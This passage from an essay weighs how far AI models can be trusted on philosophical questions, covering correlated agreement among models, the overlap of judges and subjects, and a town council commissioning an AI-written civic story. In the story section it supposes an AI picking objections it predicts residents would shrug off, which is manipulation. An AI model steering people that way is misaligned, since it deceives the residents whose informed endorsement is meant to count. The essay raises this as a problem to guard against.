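Now suppose that half the time all five models take their answer from the same source, which is also right 70% of the time, and otherwise answer independently. The probability that they are right when they all agree falls to about 74%, only slightly better than the 70% for a single model. The models that Freeborn tested often agreed where philosophers don't, but they probably learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement is weak evidence that their answers are right.

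It is also becoming harder to keep the judges separate from the systems they study. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which looks at how far 105 language models choose the same answers, acknowledges that several versions of Claude both helped with the study and were among its subjects. This is an understandable way to save time, and the author made the decisions about method, but a blind spot the models share would be hard to notice.

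Bentham's Bulldog would combine these methods and trust AIs where the methods all give similar answers. This is sensible because each method has a different weak point. But if the graders, the reasoning styles and the supposedly independent models all start from the same human intuitions, they could still all lead to the same mistake that most humans make.

### If the story is the product

On the shared-meaning account, people would ask an AI for shared meaning rather than a correct answer. For example, a town of 1,000 people might lose its main employer, and its council might ask an AI for a story about what kind of place the town is now and what its people should do together. One draft might deeply move 600 residents but make the other 400 feel like outsiders, while another gets mild approval from 900. Making the AI more accurate wouldn't settle which draft is better, because the choice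 depends on what the residents want their town to be and on how much the 400 count.

Accuracy would still matter. If the story says the founders were refugees and a historian shows they were land speculators, many residents will probably stop caring about the story. But two drafts could both contain no false statements and unite different people.

So success depends partly on whether the residents endorse the story, and liking it at first isn't enough. They should know that an AI wrote it and how the council chose it, and have a chance to hear the best objections and a rival draft. Their endorsement a year later would be better evidence than a high score on the first day. Someone other than the AI should write the objections, because an AI that could predict the residents' reactions could also pick objections that wouldn't trouble them. This is Carlsmith's manipulation problem again, and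 it is worse here because the story is meant to move people.

Residents' approval also wouldn't be enough if the story blamed the town's decline on a neighboring town. People in that town would have good reason to object, even though the story wasn't written for them.

Delegation can also remove part of what people wanted. A couple might get more elegant wedding vows from a language model than they could write themselves, but vows matter partly because the speaker chose the words. In Leventov's version, philosophy gives people stories that help them create shared meaning, so people still create the meaning themselves. The town might get more from a clumsy story that residents argued over for months than from an excellent one that an AI produced in a minute. An AI could still help with the argument, for instance by pointing out that two proposals conflict or that nobody has mentioned the town's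 teenagers.

The similarity between models is worrying for a different reason here. If thousands of towns asked the same few models for a story, they might all get variations on one outlook, perhaps including a preference for vegetarianism that few residents share. Many people would then share stories that didn't belong to anyone in particular. If philosophy aims at truth instead, it doesn't matter that every model gives the same answer, as long as the answer is right.

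Bentham's Bulldog leans towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge in the end. Someone who accepts the shared-meaning account has more reason to ask for what people would want, and then has to say which people. The interview with Dai also raised the question of whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions. Institutions might let each town live by its own story, but if one town's story implies that the next town's people don't matter, the two towns will need to settle whether that is true.
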